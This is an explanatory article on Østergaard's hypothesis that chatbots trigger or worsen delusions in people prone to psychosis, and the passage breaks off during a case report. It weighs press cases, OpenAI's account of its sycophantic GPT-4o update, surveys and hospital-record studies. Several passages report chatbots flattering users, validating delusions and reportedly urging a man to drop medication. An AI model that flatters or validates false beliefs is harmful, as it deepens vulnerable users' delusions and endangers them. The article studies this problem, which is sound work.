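# Søren Dinesen Østergaard's 2025 editorial on AI chatbots and delusions

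## What Østergaard proposed in 2023 and wrote in 2025

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025) is a three-page editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard on whether chatbots such as ChatGPT can cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard first raised the possibility in 2023, as a guess. By 2025, people had begun writing to him about episodes resembling what he had described, and the press was printing similar stories. In the editorial, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases", he judged the idea more plausible than in 2023 and called for research to test it.

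Østergaard is a deputy editor of the psychiatric journal *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, which received the editorial on 24 July 2025 and accepted it on 26 July. The journal published it online in early August and in print in October. It is an opinion piece, and its evidence consists of letters, press reports and reasoning about how chatbots work.

Østergaard is a professor at Aarhus University and leads a research unit for affective disorders (illnesses of mood, such as depression and bipolar disorder) at the university's hospital. He also builds AI tools for psychiatry. In *ChatGPT psychosis?*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, Dolan (2025) describes an algorithm that Østergaard's group trained on the health records of 24,449 Danish patients to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. About 13% of the patients it marked as high-risk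 later received one of the two diagnoses, compared with about 5% of those it marked as low-risk. The algorithm is some way from being a usable test, but Østergaard's work on such tools makes it hard to read his warnings about chatbots as hostility to AI in general.

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Nearly everything Østergaard wrote on this subject concerns delusions rather than the other parts of psychosis. Psychiatrists sort delusions by theme. Someone with a grandiose delusion believes they have a special power or mission, someone with a persecutory delusion believes that others are targeting them, and someone with a referential delusion believes that ordinary events carry a message meant for them. A person is prone to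 psychosis if past illness, family history or early symptoms raise their risk.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, a philosophical paper on the debate, point out that the main diagnostic manuals mostly leave psychosis undefined, and that the usual definition of a delusion does not clearly distinguish delusions from superstition, religious belief or conspiracy thinking. A clinician has to judge the belief against the person's life and surroundings, which nobody can do from a newspaper story. This is a large part of why Østergaard wanted clinicians involved.

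### The 2023 hypothesis

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Østergaard tried it and had what he later called a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, an Aarhus University press statement based on an interview with him. In August 2023 he described this concern in a two-page editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, "Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?"

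Østergaard wrote that corresponding with a chatbot is so lifelike that the user easily gets the impression of "a real person at the other end", a phrase quoted from the editorial in Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025). Yet the user also knows that it is a machine. Østergaard described this as cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two ideas that do not fit together, and suggested that it could feed a delusion in predisposed people. A user can relieve the strain by finding an explanation for why the machine seems alive, and a person whose grip on reality is already weak may settle on a delusional one.

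The technology's opacity makes this worse. A user who wonders why the chatbot gave a particular answer can't see how it was produced, and so has little to check an explanation against. Østergaard wrote that the inner workings of generative AI "leave ample room for speculation" and for paranoia.

He then made up some examples, phrased as a patient might put them to a doctor:

- A persecutory delusion: a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on the patient.
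- A referential delusion: the wording of a series of answers shows that the chatbot is writing "to me personally and specifically", with a message that the patient may not pass on.
- A grandiose delusion: after a night of corresponding with the chatbot, the patient has a theory about cutting carbon emissions that is going to rescue the planet, and has already sent it to Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner.

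The examples depend on different features of a chatbot. The delusions about spying and a secret message require only that the chatbot's workings be hidden from the user. In the carbon plan example, the patient talks with the chatbot all night and becomes more convinced of the plan, which is far more likely if the chatbot keeps praising it. Dolan's summary of the 2023 text mentions a chatbot that confirms far-fetched ideas, but the argument rested mostly on the chatbot's lifelike conversation and hidden workings. By 2025, Østergaard had made chatbots' agreement with users central to his argument.

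No verified case existed in 2023. Østergaard's *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), a later editorial that extends the idea to mania (a period of abnormally high mood and energy, sometimes with delusions), describes the original concern as "merely based on speculation". His practical advice in 2023 was correspondingly modest. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*, an article for physicians, quotes him advising clinicians to be aware of the possibility and to get to know chatbots themselves, so that they could understand what their patients might be reacting to.

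The title of the 2023 paper also limited the hypothesis to people prone to psychosis. Østergaard was not predicting that chatbots would make healthy people delusional.

### What had changed by July 2025

Aarhus University says Østergaard has received numerous inquiries since 2023 from chatbot users "and especially from their relatives". Dolan, summarising the 2025 editorial, adds that journalists wrote to him too, and says the letters described similar cases, in which an unusual idea hardened into a false conviction during very long chat sessions. Neither source gives a count. The letters are weak evidence because they are unexamined reports from people who chose to write, but they were the first sign that anything like the invented examples might be happening.

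Monthly views of the 2023 editorial also rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, a figure Dolan takes from the new editorial. The increase measures interest in the article. A run of news stories had just begun, and it would have raised interest whether or not chatbots were harming anyone.

Dolan also connects the rise in views with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own account of what went wrong with the update. The fault was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users whatever they say.

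OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and named mental health among the company's safety concerns.

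The cause was in a stage of training where the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, which had each looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

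OpenAI did not require its models to pass a test for sycophancy before launch. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' approval, and later called this "the wrong call".

The episode supported Østergaard's argument by showing, on the maker's own account, that a chatbot can drift into endorsing whatever the user says, and that ordinary user approval can push it there. It was not evidence that anyone had become delusional as a result. The faulty version was in use for less than a week and was gone before May began, so it can hardly explain a jump in readership between May and June, except through the news coverage.

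Østergaard's point went beyond one bad release. He told Aarhus University that developers optimise chatbots on user feedback, and that this has left them with an "unfortunate tendency to confirm and praise users". In *Chatbots and delusions* he identifies this tendency as the likely culprit, as he had in the 2025 editorial, because a chatbot's repeated agreement might carry a slightly odd thought further and further from reality. This was a change from his 2023 proposal, which pointed to the general strangeness of talking to a machine. Developers can hardly measure or reduce that strangeness, but they can do so with a chatbot's readiness to agree.

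*Psychology Today*'s survey of the press stories, from 2 July 2025, starts with a *Rolling Stone* article of May 2025 about people who had fallen into spiritual and supernatural beliefs while using chatbots. One of them reported receiving plans for a teleporter. Pieces in the online magazine *Futurism* and in *The New York Times* followed. Dolan retells the *Times* story of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a computer simulation and ended up talking to it for as much as 16 hours a day. Its answers reportedly encouraged him to give up medication and assured him that he could fly if he believed it completely. He eventually realised that something was wrong and stepped back.

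Dolan and Psychology Today present these details alongside Østergaard's hypothesis in their own articles, so the details should not count as his findings. Neither should two fatal cases often mentioned with the editorial. Aarhus University's statement describes a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness who believed he had made contact with a being called "Juliet" through ChatGPT, and a 56-year-old man whose paranoid beliefs ChatGPT appears to have confirmed. The university credits the first story to *Rolling Stone* and dates it to June 2024, probably a mistake for June 2025, since the run of such reports began only in spring 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the second case in August 2025. According to Nielsen and Osler, the man killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, that same month. The journal that published Østergaard's editorial had accepted it on 26 July,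 so he cannot have based it on this case.

### How far the claim went

According to Dolan's headline, it "appears he was right". Østergaard was more careful. He told Aarhus University, "Personally, I'm quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but then called his personal opinion "quite uninteresting" because the hypothesis still needed empirical testing. Later in the same statement he says that "we cannot be completely certain" of a causal link, though many indicators suggest one. He sounds slightly less certain in the second remark, but the fairest reading is that he believed the hypothesis and did not think he had proved it. In *Chatbots and delusions*, he likewise writes that reported cases have "substantiated" the concern of 2023, and a few paragraphs later that firm evidence is absent.

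His idea of a causal link was also fairly broad. He describes the original concern as being about chatbots that "trigger and/or maintain" delusional thinking, so prolonging an existing delusion would count as well as starting a new one.

Østergaard wanted precautions taken before there was proof. In the university's statement, he advises people prone to mental illness to be very cautious with chatbots and compares current regulation to the Wild West. Dolan reports that he asked developers for automatic safeguards that would detect signs of psychosis in a conversation, such as talk of hidden messages, and direct the user to mental-health resources. He goes furthest in the mania editorial, where he asks governments to require "psychological safety tests" before a chatbot reaches the market.

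### Where the label "AI psychosis" came from

Østergaard proposed the hypothesis, but the term "AI psychosis", which some accounts credit to him, seems to have come later and from elsewhere. Lehrer (2026) traces the term's history in the essay *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, dating its first uses to 2025, amid lawsuits over chatbots and public talk about sycophantic models, and finding no single person or outlet behind it. According to Lehrer, people credit Østergaard in retrospect with being among the first to point out the phenomenon. A September 2025 message to a linguists' mailing list, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, is consistent with that dating, since it describes the term as one that "has emerged recently".

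"AI psychosis" remains a press label, not a diagnosis, and some specialists dislike it. According to the same mailing-list message, James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *Wired* that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better. Nielsen and Osler object to the label's breadth. People apply it to old illnesses that got worse and new ones that a chatbot supposedly set off, and to users who think they are in touch with angels as well as users who have fallen in love with a chatbot. One academic definition they criticise covers any psychological or psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after heavy use of AI. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less after long chats would have "AI psychosis" without having lost touch with reality.

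Østergaard's 2023 and 2025 titles both refer to delusions, which is a narrower claim than the label suggests and easier to test.

### The research he asked for

The 2025 editorial ends with a research agenda of three tracks, which Aarhus University's statement describes most fully. Østergaard considered all three necessary because each helps explain a different aspect of the problem, and he hoped to contribute to each with colleagues.

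Østergaard first wanted case reports from clinical practice. A case report is a clinician's published account of one patient, including examination and history. Each report would describe, with the patient's consent, a delusion that emerged or worsened in connection with chatbot use. Østergaard complained that the existing material consisted of "stories from the press". Unlike a reporter, a clinician can establish whether the belief was a delusion, which illness it was part of, and whether drugs, lack of sleep or an earlier episode could account for it. If the patient shares the chat log, the clinician can also compare the dates of the conversations with those of the symptoms. Even a very good case report cannot establish what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. Many reports together would not give a rate either, because nobody knows how many similar users stayed well.

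Alongside these, researchers would interview patients who have had delusions in connection with chatbot use, to learn what the experience was like and generate hypotheses about mechanisms. Interviews could reveal, for instance, whether people trusted the chatbot because it praised them, seemed to know them, or was available at four in the morning. Press accounts and hospital notes do not record this reliably. But the people interviewed are recalling a period when their judgement failed, often after doctors, relatives and newspapers have offered them an explanation, and they may misremember what influenced them. Other studies would therefore need to test the causes that the interviews suggest.

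In the most ambitious track, which is experimental, volunteers would interact with chatbots while researchers measured changes in their thoughts, mood and brain activity. According to Dolan's account, the experiments should also vary how readily the chatbot agrees with its user. This is the part of the agenda that could establish cause and effect in the strict sense. If volunteers are assigned at random to an agreeable chatbot or one that challenges them, any later difference between the groups must come from the chatbot or from luck, and large enough groups make luck an unlikely explanation. Because researchers cannot ethically try to make a volunteer psychotic, they have to settle for small, temporary changes, such as a little more confidence in a dubious idea after an hour of chat. The experiment alone cannot show whether such a change is the beginning of what happens to a patient over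 weeks of nightly conversation.

None of the three tracks would measure how often chatbots cause delusions. That would require following large numbers of heavy chatbot users over time and comparing them with similar people who are not heavy users, and the published agenda does not include such a study. Even complete results from all three tracks could show that chatbots can cause delusions, and roughly how, without showing whether they do so in one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

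## How strong the case was in 2025, and the objections to it

### From a prediction to cases

In 2023 Østergaard described in print a kind of episode that no clinician had yet reported. Two years later, users, relatives and journalists were telling him about episodes much like it. A prediction counts for more than an explanation made afterwards, because its author can't have fitted it to the cases.

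By 2025 Østergaard could add a mechanism, sycophancy. Dolan reports that he connected it with theories of psychosis in which people give too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it. A chatbot that always agrees gives such a person more of the supporting evidence they already overrate. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, another press account of the editorial, quotes him calling these chatbots "belief-confirmers" and noting that the user is often alone with them, with nobody else there to object.

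The Decoder also reports that he saw a turning point on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. So he had a prediction, accounts that resembled it, a mechanism, and a change in the product at about the time the reports rose. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) reports that he called the prior probability of the hypothesis (how likely it is before anyone tests it) "quite high". He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested the link.

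The mechanism is the best part of the case. The prediction is less impressive than it looks, since grandiose, persecutory and referential delusions are common in psychosis anyway, and once hundreds of millions of people used chatbots, some were almost bound to have delusions about one. The prediction also matches the later accounts only fairly loosely. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist, and colleagues examined 17 cases from the press. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin lists three recurring themes: a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI is sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it. The man with the carbon plan resembles the people with revelations reasonably well, but nobody in Østergaard's invented examples fell in love with a chatbot or worshipped one.

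The evidence from timing is weaker still, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. One of the clearer cases also dates from 2021, when a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Court records later showed that a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, cites the case in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). If he is right to count it, the problem began before the 2025 update. That supports Østergaard's general hypothesis but makes it less plausible that the update was a turning point.

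### Letters, headlines and quiet clinics

The letters and page views reflect publicity as well as illness, and the newspaper stories also have limits as evidence. A 2026 review, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected press reports and warned that descriptions of users' dependence on a chatbot came from journalists and relatives, not from a validated measure. Those reports mentioned suicidal thinking or behaviour more often than any other outcome, so only some of the coverage bears on delusions. Torous adds that press stories may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, and that the people in them have often been staying up all night and avoiding company, which can push a predisposed person into psychosis even without a chatbot.

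Torous, who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he read about "AI psychosis", but it never came. He says colleagues generally aren't seeing people arrive at hospital saying that AI caused their illness.

This is decent evidence that the effect is not common, but much weaker evidence against a rare effect, which any one clinic could easily miss. Patients may also not mention chatbots unless a doctor asks. Østergaard's group later searched Danish patient records for such cases, and in *New research*, Aarhus University's statement on that study, he called the ones it found "the tip of the iceberg." He may be right, but nobody can count the cases that were missed. The better reply is that he claimed chatbots *can* cause delusions, and a biased sample can still contain genuine cases. A clinician would have to examine the people described in the letters to find out whether any of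 their cases are genuine.

### Old delusions in new technology

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that people with psychosis have always built the media of their day into their delusions. Patients have believed they were receiving personal messages from books, films, radio and television, and later from online platforms. Carlbring and Andersson treat chatbots as the latest of these media and call "AI psychosis" a "contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology".

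Many delusions have been about radio, but no sensible psychiatrist concluded that radio had caused them. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably develop schizophrenia without the chatbot too, so a delusion about a chatbot is not evidence that the chatbot caused it. This objection applies to Østergaard's 2023 examples of the spying agency and the secret message, because a radio could have played the same part in either.

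The usual reply is that a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers its user. Torous makes this point himself. He says he can convince a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot really does talk to its user, sometimes for weeks, and may agree with unreasonable ideas or profess love. Morrin points out that the mere idea of a satellite or an implanted chip has been enough to inspire paranoia, whereas a chatbot builds on what the user says, creating "a sort of echo chamber for one".

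Carlbring and Andersson concede most of this. Despite the title of their commentary, they think that interactivity may change the risk, and they describe much the same mechanism as Østergaard. Therapy for psychosis combines support with gentle confrontation, and a clinician must not collude with a delusion, but they argue that chatbots often do. They would like chatbots to detect signs of psychosis, acknowledge the user's distress without endorsing the belief, and give fewer hints of being sentient. They seem to have no practical disagreement with Østergaard on these points. The remaining dispute is over whether to call the problem new, which matters less than whether a chatbot's answers actually strengthen a false belief. The contrast with radio is a good reason to suspect that they do, but it doesn't prove it.

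### Which came first

Perhaps people use chatbots heavily because they are becoming ill. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), Sarma suggests that long chatbot sessions may be a similar sign.

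Some survey evidence fits Østergaard's argument. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States in July 2025. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 952 after removing those whose responses were incomplete or inattentive. They used a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences of the kind that can precede psychosis and how distressing those experiences were. Buck and Maheux put everyone with a distress score of 20 or more in an elevated-risk group.

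People at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. Among the 846 who had, though, they were more likely to use one intensively:

| Pattern of use | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Used a chatbot on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
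| More than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (could be chance) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of something in one group with the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. The paper's abstract lists session length among the differences, but the detailed results show no reliable difference. In this sample, the people at risk returned to the chatbot more often but did not clearly stay longer, which fits somewhat poorly with the press accounts, where very long sessions are the usual warning sign.

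Elevated-risk users also used AI differently. About 17% agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3% of the rest. Some of that difference comes from how the groups were defined, because the screening questionnaire also measures psychosis-like experiences. A high score is also much weaker evidence of high risk than a clinician's finding, and people who take paid surveys online may not resemble young adults in general.

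The main limitation is that Buck and Maheux asked all their questions at a single point in time. They acknowledge that symptoms might lead to chatbot use, that chatbot use might worsen symptoms, or that something else might cause both. Loneliness is an obvious candidate, since seeking emotional support was the motive most closely associated with risk.

If vulnerable people are drawn to chatbots, newspapers would find heavy users among the newly psychotic even if chatbots were harmless. But the same attraction would make a harmful chatbot do more damage, because it would reach the people least able to cope with it. A person can also turn to a chatbot because of early symptoms and then get worse through using it. Østergaard's hypothesis covers this case, because it includes maintaining a delusion as well as triggering one. To tell how far symptoms lead to chatbot use and how far chatbot use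 leads to symptoms, researchers would have to follow people from before the symptoms began.

### What 0.07% of users means

ChatGPT has so many users that some are certain to develop psychosis while using it, purely by coincidence. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the number at 800 million a week by October 2025. If we assume a round figure of one person in 5,000 having a first psychotic episode each year, then 160,000 ChatGPT users a year, or about 3,000 a week, would have one even if chatbots had no effect on anybody. Many of them would have been chatting with it in the days before, and some of the logs would be frightening to read.

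In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in any one week show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. Out of 800 million people, that is 560,000. This figure does not measure the size of an epidemic.

Many of the people counted in OpenAI's estimate may be healthy. OpenAI called the estimate initial and warned that any system that catches a useful share of such rare conversations will also flag harmless ones. For example, if a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags just 0.1% of healthy people, it will flag about ten healthy people for each person who has the condition.

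Even if all 560,000 people really were ill, psychosis was around long before chatbots. *Prevalence of Mental Disorders in the WHO Eastern Mediterranean Region*, a review that pooled surveys from that region, estimated that about 0.5% of people had psychosis, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 0.9%. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate, 4 million of them would have psychosis, about seven times OpenAI's number. That gap doesn't show that ChatGPT protects people. The two percentages can't sensibly be compared, because OpenAI counted only people whose messages showed signs of illness in a particular week, it included mania, and its users are a different population.

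Inferring anything about cause from OpenAI's figure of 0.07% would require the rate of the same signs, measured in the same way, among similar people who do not use ChatGPT. If that rate were 0.035%, the signs would be twice as common among users. If it were 0.07%, there would be no difference, and if it were 0.14%, the signs would be half as common among users. Even a doubled rate might only mean that people who are becoming ill use chatbots more.

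Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, still rely on OpenAI's figure, writing that the rate in their hospital's records, 0.013%, "converges" with it. But their rate is a share of mental-health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week, so even an exact match would not be evidence for either figure.

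None of this refutes Østergaard, who wrote his editorial before OpenAI released the figure. With so many users, even a tiny effect would matter. One extra case for every 100,000 weekly users would be 8,000 people, and they would not stand out among the ordinary cases.

### Whether it is psychosis at all

In the 17 press cases, Morrin saw clear signs of delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought he would expect in a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Some critics conclude that "psychosis" is the wrong word. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI psychosis isn't really psychosis*, argues that these people either have very unusual beliefs, which is not psychosis, or are developing a psychosis whose content the chatbot has shaped.

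The argument goes too far if it means that delusions alone are never enough to count as psychosis. Hudon and Stip read the American diagnostic manual as defining psychosis by one or more core symptoms, including delusions. They keep "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label, without making a causal claim. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", because the popular term implies a cause that nobody has established.

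Torous objects, more practically, that any case involving AI now gets the label, and that the people whom a chatbot may really have made ill are "getting drowned out". With two co-authors, he has proposed sorting cases by the chatbot's role. It may be the catalyst of new symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, the amplifier of existing symptoms, the co-author of a story that leads the user into risky acts, or simply the object of the delusion. The criticism of the label mostly doesn't apply to Østergaard, who has written about delusions from the start. But he is less clear about the roles, because "trigger and/or maintain" covers both a catalyst and an amplifier, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

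### Acting before proof

Østergaard does not want doctors or governments to wait for all this to be settled. In the 2026 Aarhus statement, he argued that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and advised caution. He wants clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients. He had already asked for safety tests before release. He now added that leaving companies to judge the safety of their own products had proved too risky, and that "regulation is needed at a central level". He compared the situation to social media, which countries began to regulate some 20 years after it spread around the world. In the same statement, he acknowledged that his group's study did not show causation.

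The advice to patients has little downside and is easy to reverse, so fairly weak evidence can justify it. Still, following it can mean giving up something useful. According to Aarhus University, some patients use chatbots in ways that may be constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, about half of the elevated-risk users regarded a chatbot as a friend and nearly half as a therapist. Some of them would presumably lose something they value. The Decoder reports that Altman, who has an obvious commercial interest, wrote that using ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach "can be really good". Carlbring and Andersson, who declare no such interest, also think that well-designed chatbots could help with early intervention. Østergaard responds that chatbot therapy needs controlled trials as rigorous as those for any other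 treatment, and that the trials so far have not impressed him.

Compulsory tests need stronger evidence, because someone has to decide what a chatbot must do to pass. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was adding mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. When it had clinicians rate its models' answers to difficult mental-health conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A regulator would face the same disagreement, though probably not over the worst answers, such as telling a man he could fly.

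Østergaard's advice to patients is sound if chatbot use contributes to delusions in people who are already ill, and the sceptics come close to accepting this. Torous thinks chatbots more often amplify delusions than start them, and Sarma allows that they may make an episode worse or bring it on earlier. A warning to the general public would be justified only if chatbots can also contribute to delusions in people with no earlier mental illness. Torous calls that very rare. Sarma thinks it unlikely without some underlying vulnerability, but says "we don't know for sure".

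The case for testing chatbots for sycophancy depends on whether sycophancy causes the harm. In one of Torous's own examples, a patient is managing a mental illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. They sleep less, see fewer people and get worse. This could happen without the chatbot agreeing with any false belief, so the chatbot could pass a test for sycophancy.

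## Whether chatbots start delusions or worsen them: evidence from clinics

A chatbot starts a delusion if the person would not have become delusional without it. It worsens one if the person was already delusional, or heading that way, and the chatbot made the belief firmer, longer-lasting or more dangerous. Østergaard's hypothesis covers both, but the people at risk differ. If chatbots only worsen delusions, the danger is mostly to people with a psychotic illness, many of whom have a doctor who can warn them. If chatbots can also start delusions in healthy people, warnings given in psychiatric clinics will not reach most of those at risk.

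Some cases fall between starting a delusion and worsening one. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma describes people who were perhaps "always going to get sick" but got sick sooner or more severely because of the chatbot. Before their first episode, these people have no diagnosis and may not know that advice addressed to "people prone to psychosis" applies to them.

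To tell whether a chatbot started a delusion or worsened it, a doctor needs to know whether the delusion came before the heavy use and what the chatbot wrote. Hospital records contain a little of this information for many patients, while a case report has much more detail but usually covers only one.

### Two searches of hospital records

Østergaard's own group made the first search. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of the public psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Staff had written more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated with ChatGPT (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*),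 and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each of these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The researchers judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients. The possible harm most often involved delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). It involved mania in fewer than five. Another 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

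The 38 cases among 54,000 patients cannot show what share of psychiatric patients chatbots harm. (The resulting 0.07% matches OpenAI's weekly figure by coincidence.) Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case was counted only if somebody mentioned the chatbot, the clinician thought it worth writing down, and the note contained one of the search terms. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or "an AI". The 54,000 also include an unknown number of people who never used a chatbot, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first three months of the period.

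All of that pushes the figure below the true rate of harm among users, but other factors inflate it. The researchers were looking for possible harm, and their criteria included chatbots that were only the object of a delusion. A patient who believed that ChatGPT was spying on them could be one of the 11, even if the chatbot had done nothing to encourage the idea. We also can't say that chatbots harmed 38 of 126 users, because clinicians are more likely to record chatbot use that causes problems than harmless use, such as help with a shopping list.

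The study shows that clinicians were recording such cases early on, in ordinary care. The search ended on 12 June 2025, little more than a month after the *Rolling Stone* article, so publicity can't explain most of the notes. Aarhus University reports a clear increase in such notes over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual patients, so readers can't check whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first in any of the study's 11 cases. The university referred to worsened delusions in its statement. Worsening is plausible for people already in psychiatric care, although some of them may have been there for the first time.

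Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried to distinguish delusions that chatbots start from those they worsen. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, whereas Torous told Harvard University the opposite about his own clinics. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words connected with AI, and kept the 73 matching patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

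Two raters sorted the 73 patients by reading their notes. They judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 cases, which they called "AI psychosis". Another 17 patients had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. This last group was as large as the first, which fits Carlbring and Andersson's argument that patients build whatever technology is around them into their beliefs.

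The raters then assigned the 28 "AI psychosis" patients to the four roles that Torous and his co-authors had proposed:

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 (64.3%) |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 (21.4%) |
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 (10.7%) |
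| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 (3.6%) |

By this count, chatbots worsened delusions six times as often as they started them. But 17 of the 28 patients (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 harmless users and eight of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use.

Most of the 17 patients in a first psychotic episode seem to have been unwell in some way before they became psychotic. Of all 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Those 25 must include at least 14 of the first-episode patients, although the records may count drugs that doctors prescribed during the episode itself. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about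 what is happening to them, which would make a chatbot that always has an answer unusually attractive.

That explanation is reasonable, but a more ordinary one might be enough. Doctors take a much fuller history from a patient who is psychotic for the first time than from one they have treated for ten years, so they are more likely to learn about the new patient's chatbot use.

The ratings are also fairly uncertain. The raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83.3% of cases, but they worked only from the notes and used categories that nobody has validated clinically. To tell a catalyst from an amplifier, a rater needs to know whether the patient had symptoms before using the chatbot, and an emergency department note may not record that. A rater who saw a history of treatment would be more likely to choose "amplifier". The absence of cases rated "co-author" probably has more to do with the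 notes than with the patients, because it is hard to recognise a story built up over hundreds of messages without seeing any of them.

Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the study period fell after that date, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so this is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular.

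### Patients with other reasons to become psychotic

The first detailed case came from the University of California, San Francisco. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models operate. She took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and also had depression and anxiety, but she had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

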